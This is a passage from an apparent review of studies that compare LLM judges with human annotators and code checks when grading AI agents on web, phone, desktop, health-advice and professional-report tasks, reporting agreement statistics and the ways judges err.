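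Some of the changes corrected real oversights. One annotator had passed an agent that found the neighbourhood maps the user wanted but never gave the user the list. The same annotator had accepted an agent's answer to a search for the cheapest used Porsche, although a cheaper one was still visible in the results. But people can defer to a confident explanation, and this design can't separate deference from real correction. Showing the annotators a few deliberately wrong verdicts would have helped, since an annotator who accepts those is deferring.

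The second labels also favour the Universal Verifier over the older judges, because the annotators never read the older judges' reasons. The study's main claim is that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is true with the second labels, where its agreement with people was 0.58, against 0.53 between two annotators. It is not true with independent labels, where the figures were 0.39 and 0.57. The false-pass rate stayed low with the independent labels, at 5%. The main claim also holds for process scores, where the judge's kappa with independent labels was 0.43 and two annotators reached 0.36 to 0.45, depending on how they expressed the score. Annotators evidently found it harder to agree on whether an agent had worked well than on whether it had finished.

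### Phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of judges on MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 trials by four agents across 289 tasks on Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each trial, then discussed any disagreements. Before the discussion, pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time. In the final labels, 53% of the trials were successes.

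The study combined six judge designs with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate combination was Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest design, in which the model reads the actions and up to 48 small screenshots spread evenly over the trial. No other design was significantly more accurate than this one with any of the five models. With GPT-5-mini, the simple design used about 3,500 tokens per trial, compared with 21,900 for one of the more elaborate designs. WebJudge scored about 3 percentage points lower than the simple design and used 20 times as many tokens.

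This seems to contradict the Universal Verifier study, in which a complicated design did best, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the Universal Verifier, and the tasks differ. Many of the web tasks ask the agent to find and report facts, which gives it more chances to state something false. Both studies found that a judge needs to see the whole trial. On phones, giving the simple judge 48 screenshots instead of the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points. Beyond that, more screenshots helped only if they stayed legible. For the same total number of pixels, 192 tiny screenshots gave worse results than 12 or 48 larger ones.

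GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B tended to err in opposite directions on trials that at least four of the five previously published judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such trials, mostly false fails, often because the judge relied on the last screen and overlooked a success earlier in the trial. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and 71 of them were false passes. Typically the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition, such as choosing the *nearest* car park.

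An evaluator who compares agents needs a judge that avoids both false passes and false failures. The choice of judge could move an entry by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24 combinations of agent and task set. Judges with higher balanced accuracy ranked the agents more faithfully, but a judge's precision (the share of its passes that are correct) was unrelated to how faithfully it ranked them. A judge can reach high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, but it then underrates agents whose successes are less obvious.

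For iOSWorld's simulated iPhone, Jang and colleagues had four annotators label 128 trials by Claude Opus 4.6, with one annotator per trial. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with them on 89% of the trials, for a kappa of 0.77. The full GPT-5.4, a larger model, did much worse, with a kappa of 0.51. It gave one false pass and 27 false fails, rejecting about half of the trials that people had passed. GPT-5.2 was also strict on web tasks.

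*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulator, apps and fictional user. Its 130 tasks leave out details that the agent must infer from the user's history or ask about. For instance, the user may say only "book me a table for dinner tomorrow night" when they want a table for three at 7:30. On 100 labelled trials, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the annotators on 97% of outcomes (kappa 0.94).

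The judge's prompt in iPrefBench includes the user's true preferences and the details that the agent had to ask for, which few judges have in normal use. The judge can therefore check the booking against concrete criteria such as "three people, 7:30". The iOSWorld judge didn't have this information, and its errors were concentrated in criteria that left room for interpretation. It made no mistakes on whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but it was wrong on 15% of the criteria about whether the agent had reported or answered correctly. The two studies also used different judge models, agents and annotators, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.94 can't be attributed to the extra information alone.

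### Labels for individual steps

An outcome label doesn't show where a failed trial went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing the previous one. For each step of a transcript, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled every trial before seeing the annotator's labels.

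The next table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with the reviewers. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common label.

| Question about each step | Judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
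| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge came close to the reviewers on completion but fell far behind on feasibility and progress. Those two questions are harder for people too. A menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a code change that adds a feature but introduces a bug could count as progress or not. The judge was also too optimistic about feasibility, marking only 5.1% of subgoals as infeasible, while annotators marked 15.3%. With reasoning turned off, the judge marked 9.7%, so reasoning made this error worse.

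OSWorld-Pro's headline score is the share of tasks on which an agent completes every feasible subgoal. It uses human labels for feasibility, which the judge is worst at assessing. The judge correctly determined the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. But a task has about nine subgoals, so if the judge's errors were independent, roughly 43% of tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict. The real share should be lower because errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, but accuracy per subgoal still overstates the accuracy of an all-or-nothing score.

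Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, also score the process, using 320 office, travel, finance and similar tasks. A judge rates each turn from 0 to 1 for alignment with the goal ($g$), efficiency ($e$), use of information ($i$) and checking of results ($v$):

$$\text{turn score} = g \times (0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v)$$

A turn that pursues the wrong goal therefore scores zero, however efficient it is. An agent that never checks its results can still get 0.8. The rubrics describe what each rating looks like for each task, with about 39 items per task. Four judge models gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.81, which suggests that the rubrics leave models little room for interpretation. This agreement doesn't show that people would give the same scores, since all four models could share an error.

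### Reading the figures together

The table lists what each figure for agreement with people measures. Its order has no significance.

| Study | What people labelled | Procedure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, first set | Outcomes of 140 web trials | In-house annotators; the designers tuned the judge on the same trials | Kappa 0.64 | None given |
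| Rosset and colleagues, second set | Outcomes of 106 web trials | Two annotators, before and after seeing the verdict | Kappa 0.39 before, 0.58 after | Kappa 0.57 before, 0.53 after |
| Wang and colleagues, phones | Outcomes of 931 trials | Two to four annotators, then discussion | 76–91% raw agreement | 88% raw agreement |
| Jang and colleagues | Outcomes of 128 phone trials | One annotator per trial | Kappa 0.77 | Not measured |
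| Ning and colleagues | Outcomes of 100 phone trials | One annotator per trial; the judge has the user's true preferences | Kappa 0.94 | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, desktops | Steps in 305 tasks | Annotator and reviewer, separately | Macro-F1 62–97 | Macro-F1 92–98 |

The mix of successes and failures affects these numbers. The Universal Verifier agreed with the second labels on 88% of the 106 web trials, and the best phone judge agreed with people on 91% of trials, but their kappas are further apart, at 0.58 and about 0.82 (the latter calculated from the published rates). By a similar calculation, annotators passed only about 18 of the web trials, so a judge that failed every trial would have agreed with them on 83%. On the phone trials, such a judge would have agreed with people on 47%. The small number of successes also makes the Universal Verifier's 31% false-fail rate on the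 web trials imprecise.

In both iPhone studies, judges agreed with humans less on single criteria than on whole trials. Kappa was 0.69 against 0.77 in iOSWorld and 0.89 against 0.94 in iPrefBench. In iPrefBench, a trial fails if it misses any criterion, so a wrong verdict on a second criterion often doesn't change the trial's result. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower figure in iOSWorld to the large share of criteria that agents met, which raises chance agreement. That explains only a small part of the difference, because raw agreement was also lower.

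A judge's agreement with humans can depend on the agent, even when the judge, prompt and tasks stay the same. The kappa of iOSWorld's judge was 0.77 on the original set of trials, but 0.49 on trials by Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 on trials by GPT-5.4 Mini. The two lower figures come from only 32 trials each, and the annotators had less preparation than for the original set, so the true drop may be smaller.

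## How closely do judges match experts on reports and other open-ended work?

Open-ended work, such as a market report, advice about chest pain or a reply to an angry customer, has no single correct form, and two experts may disagree about the same piece. When they do, no judge can match both, so studies usually compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

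### The first comparisons, in 2025

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, is a set of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. The results are documents, spreadsheets, slide decks and other files. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5. The grader and the experts scored a comparison 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. With $H$ for one expert's score and $A$ for the score of the grader or a second expert,

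$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |H - A|$$

The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50%, so even the experts agreed only moderately.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. An evaluator who tests a grader on mediocre work will therefore overestimate how well it compares two strong pieces. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it favoured models from its own family. The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not grade reliably. Some of those 12 required internet access or programming languages it couldn't run. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

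*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. The researchers wrote each paper's rubric with one of its authors and divided the work into 8,316 small pass-or-fail requirements. The judge grades one requirement at a time, after reading the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, while the judge, running on o3-mini, costs about $66 per attempt.

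To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of replications of five papers that they graded by hand. The o3-mini judge reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. A judge running on o1 reached 0.84 at more than 12 times the cost. The researchers acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert. JudgeEval treats the human grades as correct, so the F1 doesn't show how often a second expert would disagree with them. The researchers made the replications from scratch or by altering the original code, so these may not contain the mistakes that agents typically make.

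OpenAI's HealthBench grades chatbots' answers to health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades each answer against them. To check GPT-4.1, physicians labelled answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 labels, which cover 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

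GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, while a grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the subject, and physicians agreed with each other about as often.

### Later tests of health graders

*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the HealthBench comparison with a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B. The grader scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 when measured against their colleagues on the same cases. By this measure, the grader was at least as good as a typical physician in the study.

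But *MeditronFO* also found that changing the grader changed a model's score considerably. Gemma's score for gpt-oss-120b was 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions. The gap varied by type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. Both graders match physicians about equally well by macro-F1, but that measure doesn't show whether a grader's mistakes are mostly lenient or strict. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even if both have passed the same validation.

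*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, is less favourable to the graders. On 52 of the original English conversations, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The sample contains only 412 combinations of answer and criterion, and the graders differed from those in *MeditronFO*, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Two physicians who labelled the Japanese version agreed on 75.6% of the items (Cohen's kappa 0.51), so agreement between physicians seems to be moderate in both languages.

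Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They suggest the panel was probably more consistent than any one clinician rather than better at medicine.

### Professional and research reports

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests models on reports that a senior professional might request from a junior colleague. Its 80 tasks come from physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, a specialist wrote 15 to 60 criteria and marked whether reports from three models met each one, giving 7,347 labels. Two other specialists in the same field relabelled 1,127 of these. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.91.

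The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 0.79. It did much better in physics (0.87) and consulting (0.83) than in finance (0.72) and chemistry (0.70), so the overall figure is a poor guide to how well it would grade chemistry reports. More reasoning didn't reliably help, because it often made judges favour one model's reports more, even as it made them more accurate.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), agents plan scientific experiments and a judge scores their reasoning. The judge scored each transcript on how well the agent predicted results, and these scores had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 with experts' scores. The correlation between experts was 0.65, so the judge's rankings matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' rankings matched each other.

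Some evaluations of research agents publish scores before testing the judge. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), in which agents summarise clinical evidence, scored agents with two judges while its comparison with physicians was still in preparation. Its plan fixes the rule for choosing between the judges in advance, so the researchers cannot pick whichever gives the more convenient result. It also treats each version of a judge as a separate rater, a sensible precaution given how much the change of grader mattered on HealthBench.

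### Travel plans and agents' values

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TravelBench, a set of 1,100 requests from users of a Chinese map service. In half of the solvable tasks, the agent must ask the user for more information. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rates these conversations from 1 to 5 on planning, use of information, presentation and interaction with the user. Its ratings differed from people's by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.48 between two people.

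That average difference is small, but a judge that always answered 4 would also have a small one if people gave nearly every conversation a 4. The judge gave stronger agents mostly high ratings, so a test on their work alone would be easier to pass. The judge's ratings barely changed when it graded the same conversations again. A second model call reviewed its scores for mistakes and lowered 3.3% of them in a sample of 1,500, mostly because the judge had missed something the agent had made up.

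*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) grades which of two conflicting values an agent's behaviour favours. Each task has a rubric that describes the behaviour for a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each item. Three psychologists scored 100 transcripts without knowing the model or the judge's scores. The judge's score exactly matched the humans' on 91.8% of 1,080 items.

The most common disagreement was over-crediting, where the judge gave a 2 and the psychologists a 1. The psychologists had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, so part of the judge's apparent leniency could come from following that rule less strictly rather than from misreading the transcript.

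The psychologists' average total for each value had an intraclass correlation of 0.86, which corresponds to about 0.67 for a single psychologist. The judge's totals had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the psychologists' average. The judge also matched the psychologists in 92 of the 100 cases on whether a transcript favoured the first value, favoured the second or was nearly balanced. It correctly identified 12 of the 15 nearly balanced cases.

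The psychologists had to apply the rubric exactly as written. The 91.8% therefore measures how similarly the judge and the humans apply the rubric, not whether the rubric captures the values well.

### Do checkable items raise agreement?

*PRBench* (2025), a set of legal and financial tasks, makes the usual argument for rubrics, that self-contained criteria make grading objective and keep style from influencing it. If so, people should agree more about narrow items than about a whole piece of work. The table lists five comparisons, roughly from the broadest question to the narrowest. They use different statistics, so the figures in a column can't be ranked directly.

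| Study | What the raters decided | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 71% agreement | 66% agreement |
| Cheng and colleagues | How good a conversation is in four respects | 0.48 points apart | 0.52 points apart |
| *MeditronFO* | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | Macro-F1 0.67 | Macro-F1 0.70 |
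| Dong and colleagues | Which described behaviour a transcript shows | Intraclass correlation of totals about 0.67 for one rater | 91.8% identical item scores |
| Wang and colleagues, ProfBench | Whether a report makes a specific point | Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | Macro-F1 0.79 |

The third and fifth rows are the most informative, because raters in both studies gave yes-or-no answers about written criteria. The HealthBench criteria in that test were general because they had to fit thousands of cases. Each ProfBench criterion applies to only one task. For example, one criterion for a memo about a fund that raises money for vaccines is whether the memo warns that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two finance specialists are unlikely to disagree about that. Reviewers had also sent back 41.4% of the ProfBench criteria for improvement.

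Physicians often disagreed about general items, so a verdict has to be divided into specific items to produce agreement. This evidence is indirect, because the studies differ in subject and raters. A direct test would have the same people grade the same work both ways.

Specific criteria seem to help people more than they help judges. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on HealthBench and 0.76 on ProfBench, a small gain given how much more closely the ProfBench specialists agreed than the HealthBench physicians. The physicians' disagreement limits how well any grader can score on HealthBench, but the ProfBench specialists nearly always agree, so most of the remaining errors there are probably the judge's. The judges in that study date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

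High agreement on small items can also come from how a study counts agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a judge decide whether agents had met each of a task's subgoals, and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. But it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. The judge and the human are most likely to differ on those cases, so the true kappas are probably lower.

### Does the total capture overall quality?

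A judge that often errs on single criteria can still get the total right if its errors cancel out. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose for ProfBench gave three models weighted scores that differed from the human scores by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Other judges' errors did not cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning had a macro-F1 of 0.74, not far below the best, but for the three models, the share of criteria it marked as met was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than the specialists' share.

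Averages over many tasks are also steadier than the score of a single piece of work. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers, and their scores for each conversation differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks. So a rubric score can be useful for comparing two agents over hundreds of tasks but a poor basis for accepting or rejecting one report.

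A rubric score may not match an expert's overall preference even when every item is graded correctly, because the rubric may leave out something the expert cares about or give it too little weight. GDPval's experts considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in their comparisons and was particularly strong on appearance, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, and a rubric with that balance might well have ranked GPT-5 first.

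*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) starts from experts' overall preferences instead. Sixteen experts compared pairs of research reports and chose the one they preferred, with at least three experts for each pair. The paper then uses the majority choices to train a model that writes a separate rubric for each research question, because generic criteria express such preferences poorly. *DEER* (2025), by contrast, assesses every report under the same seven dimensions and 25 sub-dimensions, with 101 items for scoring quality. A shared structure makes reports easier to compare, but it may miss what matters most for a particular question.

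Dong and colleagues compared rubric scores with people's overall verdicts on 300 transcripts. The two agreed on which value the agent had favoured in 274 cases (91%). This is encouraging, but the comparison did not cover how good the agent's work was. Psychologists had also already checked that the behaviours in the rubrics represented the values.

None of these results shows that experts usually prefer the report with the higher rubric score. An evaluator can check this on a small sample by asking experts to choose between two reports before they see the rubric. If the report they reject often scores higher, the experts' reasons should show which criterion is missing or has the wrong weight.

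### Missing information, values and taste

Better criteria can resolve a disagreement between raters only if they would agree once they understood the question the same way. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for such cases in HealthBench, using tags that physicians had assigned to the conversations in a separate group process.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
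|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation was unclear or left out information. An evaluator can prevent some of this disagreement by adding the patient's age or symptoms to the task. Physicians disagreed no more often when the medical question had no settled answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

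That solution doesn't work if the task tests whether the agent asks for the missing information. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30%. In such a task, it should help to name the question the agent has to ask, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, so that raters don't each have to decide which questions were necessary.

Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though. Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, account for just 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion accounts for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on neither the physician nor the criterion alone. Some of that is probably inattention or chance, and some may be real differences of opinion that appear only in certain cases, such as how much risk to accept before sending someone to hospital.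 Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician labelled the same case twice. Evaluators can do so by giving raters some of the same work again after a few weeks. Two raters who both repeat their opposing verdicts probably have different standards, but if one of them changes their verdict, the disagreement may be chance.

Matters of taste are easy to grade when the evaluator has the relevant person's preferences in writing. In iPrefBench, the judge had a written record of a fictional phone user's preferences, so whether the user likes to eat at 7:30, for example, was a question of fact. The judge rarely disagreed with human annotators. An alternative judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the original judge on 95.9% of the criteria about personal preferences, for a kappa of 0.92.

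A definition lets a judge grade a quality like originality without reference to a particular person's preferences, but the scores apply only to originality as defined. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in simulated rooms where the obvious solution to a problem, such as dealing with a beehive, fails. A judge scores unsuccessful attempts for originality, defined as a departure from an object's normal use. Qwen3-235B scored 2.76 and GPT-5.4 scored 2.65, but GPT-5.4 found 27 of the 56 possible solutions and Qwen3-235B found only 22. Someone who considers an unexpected solution with ordinary tools more original than an odd use of an object would rank the two models differently, without misreading the attempts.

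Judging the tone of a support conversation involves both kinds of question. We can check whether the agent apologised for a delay and gave a date for the refund, but whether a breezy reply was pleasant depends on the customer. Suppose 60% of customers like the reply and 40% don't. Two customers chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, while a judge that labels the reply pleasant will agree with 60% of them, the most any single verdict can achieve. The judge can therefore agree with customers more often than they agree with each other without having better taste, and the 40% who disagree with it aren't mistaken.

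The evaluator then has to choose between two meanings for the score. It can be a forecast of the share of a named group that would approve, in which case the judge should give a percentage, such as 60%, and the evaluator should compare its forecasts with the actual shares over many replies. Or it can measure compliance with a standard that the company has set, such as "formal, with no jokes", in which case the raters in the validation study should apply that standard even if their own preferences differ.

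## What happens when a judge and a code check grade the same attempts?

LLM judges and code checks often disagree on the same attempt, and human labels can show which is wrong. In the published comparisons, code has more often failed good work, and judges have more often passed bad work. But a check with a single condition can be very lenient, and a stronger model or a longer prompt can make a judge too strict.

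### Official rules and judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compares the verdicts of 12 judges and the tasks' official rules with human labels on 1,302 transcripts of agents working on web tasks. The tasks come from five sets and include shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in business software. Six researchers who study web agents labelled the transcripts. A second annotator relabelled one agent's transcripts on WebArena, one of the five sets, and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

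The agents and judges ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that were correct, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader passed.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
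| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

Every judge had precision below 70%, so more than 30% of the trials each one passed were failures. The rules' passes were more often correct, but the rules rejected 44% of the successful trials. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of reported successes to real ones. This ratio is about 0.67 for the rules and 1.19 for GPT-4o, so the rules understated the agents' success rate by about a third and GPT-4o overstated it by about a fifth.

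Many of the rules' mistakes came from answers in the wrong form. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the park's name, so it rejected an agent's full sentence naming Acadia National Park. The rules also passed attempts that had failed. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, only 25% of the rules' passes were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-4o's, though agents rarely succeeded there and both figures probably rest on few trials.

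The judges read the agent's actions and reasoning but saw only the last page it reached. In one trial, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. Giving the judge more information about the last page didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot and 62.1% with both a screenshot and a text version of the page. Its precision was much lower for unwanted side effects, which appeared in only about 7% of the transcripts it flagged for them.

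The errors also affected the agents' ranking. These are the completion rates on WebArena according to each grader:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success rate and the rules understated every one, yet both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, which the experts did not. The rules understated GPT-4o's rate by about 17 percentage points but Qwen2.5-VL's by only about 4, while the judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's rate the most. The percentages imply about 78 tasks per agent, so both wrong rankings depend on only two or three tasks.

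### Airline and retail trials with a database to check

Im made the same kind of comparison on τ²-bench, where the agent has to follow a written policy and code can inspect the final database. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, produced 2,160 trials of 90 airline and retail tasks. Im graded every trial with the benchmark's database scoring, with GPT-4.1 mini as a judge, and with the simple write check, which compares whether a write was expected with whether one occurred.

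The judge passed about 96% of all trials, which helps explain why it agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with database scoring only 56.2% of the time. A judge that passed 96% of trials at random would still agree with itself about 92% of the time, and one that passed every trial would agree with database scoring 53.4% of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that database scoring failed. Its agreement with database scoring ranged from 48.8% for the weaker agent on airline tasks to 68.3% for the stronger agent on retail tasks. We'd expect this pattern from a judge that passes nearly everything, because its agreement with database scoring depends mostly on how often the agent succeeds.

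Two annotators then labelled 120 of the trials without seeing any grader's verdict or the reference answer. One label recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly, by fulfilling a legitimate request or properly refusing an illegitimate one. Im also graded these 120 trials with two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each judge received the full transcript, once with the airline's or shop's policy and once without it. The table compares the graders' verdicts with the annotators' labels. The two error rates are calculated from Im's published figures, which weight the sample to represent all 2,160 trials.

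| Grader | Agreement with people | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Forbidden writes it passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database scoring | 82% | 16% | 20% | 0 |
| Write check | 77% | 50% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 89% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 89% | 0% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 77% | 9% | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 62% | 79% | 8% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 23% | 6 |
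| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0% | 74% | 0 |

Database scoring agreed most with the annotators, but it still failed a fifth of the trials they considered successful. The two GPT-4.1 judges agreed with the annotators barely more often than a judge that passes everything, which would agree on 57% of trials. Im shortened long transcripts and tool results in the main experiment, but the missing text doesn't explain the judges' poor agreement. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes with the shortened text and ten with the full text.

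The write check caught every forbidden write, but Im's definition guaranteed this. Im counted a trial as a forbidden write if the annotators rejected the agent's decision about changing data and an unexpected write had occurred. The check detects exactly the second condition. A fairer test is the 53 trials in which the annotators considered the decision about changing data wrong for any reason. Database scoring marked 40 of these as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, the write check 24 and GPT-4.1 mini six. Most of the trials that the write check missed involved an expected write that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

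The write check's main advantages are that it costs almost nothing and rarely rejects good work. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people slightly less often than the check did, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 14 points worse to 8 points better, so the study can't establish which is more accurate. They do make different mistakes, as the check passed half of all failures and GPT-5.6 Sol passed less than a third.

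### The effect of adding the policy

The judge that passed the forbidden cancellation had not seen the airline's policy. Adding the policy made almost no difference to the verdicts of the two GPT-4.1 judges. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, up from five, but it also failed 40 of the 55 trials that the annotators had approved in every respect, up from 11.

Overall, the policy made the judge worse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes it passed and the share of failures it caught, fell from about 73% to 63%. An evaluator who looked only at the forbidden writes would have concluded that the policy had fixed the judge.

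Im doesn't establish why the policy had this effect. Perhaps the judge failed trials for small procedural slips, while the annotators asked whether the agent had handled the request correctly in the end. If so, telling the judge which breaches should fail a trial might help more than the policy alone.

The annotators also disagreed about policy compliance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, even after they had narrowed the criterion, compared with 0.69 for task correctness. They then resolved the remaining disagreements to produce final labels. Database scoring, the write check and GPT-4.1 mini (with or without the policy) matched the compliance labels in 60 to 67% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy matched them in 46%. Calling every trial compliant would have matched 69%. None of these graders is a usable measure of policy compliance, and the labels are too uncertain to rank them.

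Im's study has a narrow basis. The trials come from two customer service domains and two agents of the same model family, and the judges are all OpenAI models given essentially the same prompt. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, though the main comparisons held when Im used only the labels on which they had agreed independently. The sample also includes only 11 forbidden writes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 28% to 79%.

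### Showing the judge the expected tool calls

A judge given a policy has to work out what its general rules require in each case, while a reference answer already contains the result. Verma and colleagues used their 3,808 business workflows to test whether judges do better with a reference answer. In each workflow, an agent writes down the tool calls it would make, and nobody runs them. Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with the harder versions worded more vaguely but the expected calls unchanged.

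Five models wrote the calls. Six judges scored them on the four points that the program also scores (choice of tools, argument names, order and coverage), giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They did this once with the expected calls in the prompt and once without. If $p$ is the program's score on a point and $\ell$ is the judge's, then

$$\text{alignment} = 100 \times \text{average of } \left(1 - |p - \ell|\right)$$

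Verma and colleagues report that when six judges graded hard requests without the expected calls, all of them reached 77 to 82% alignment, whatever their size. Individual results ranged more widely, from 69% on the weakest agent's calls to 85% on Llama 3.3 70B's, but for any one agent the six judges were within about four points of each other. Combining all six gave 79.5%, no better than the best single judge.

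The formula makes an alignment near 80% easy to reach. A judge that gives full marks to everything has an alignment equal to the agents' average score from the program. The last row of the next table shows this baseline. All figures are averages over the five agents, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Easy, without expected calls | Easy, with them | Hard, without expected calls | Hard, with them |
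|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.6 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.4 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| Full marks for everything | 88.9 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

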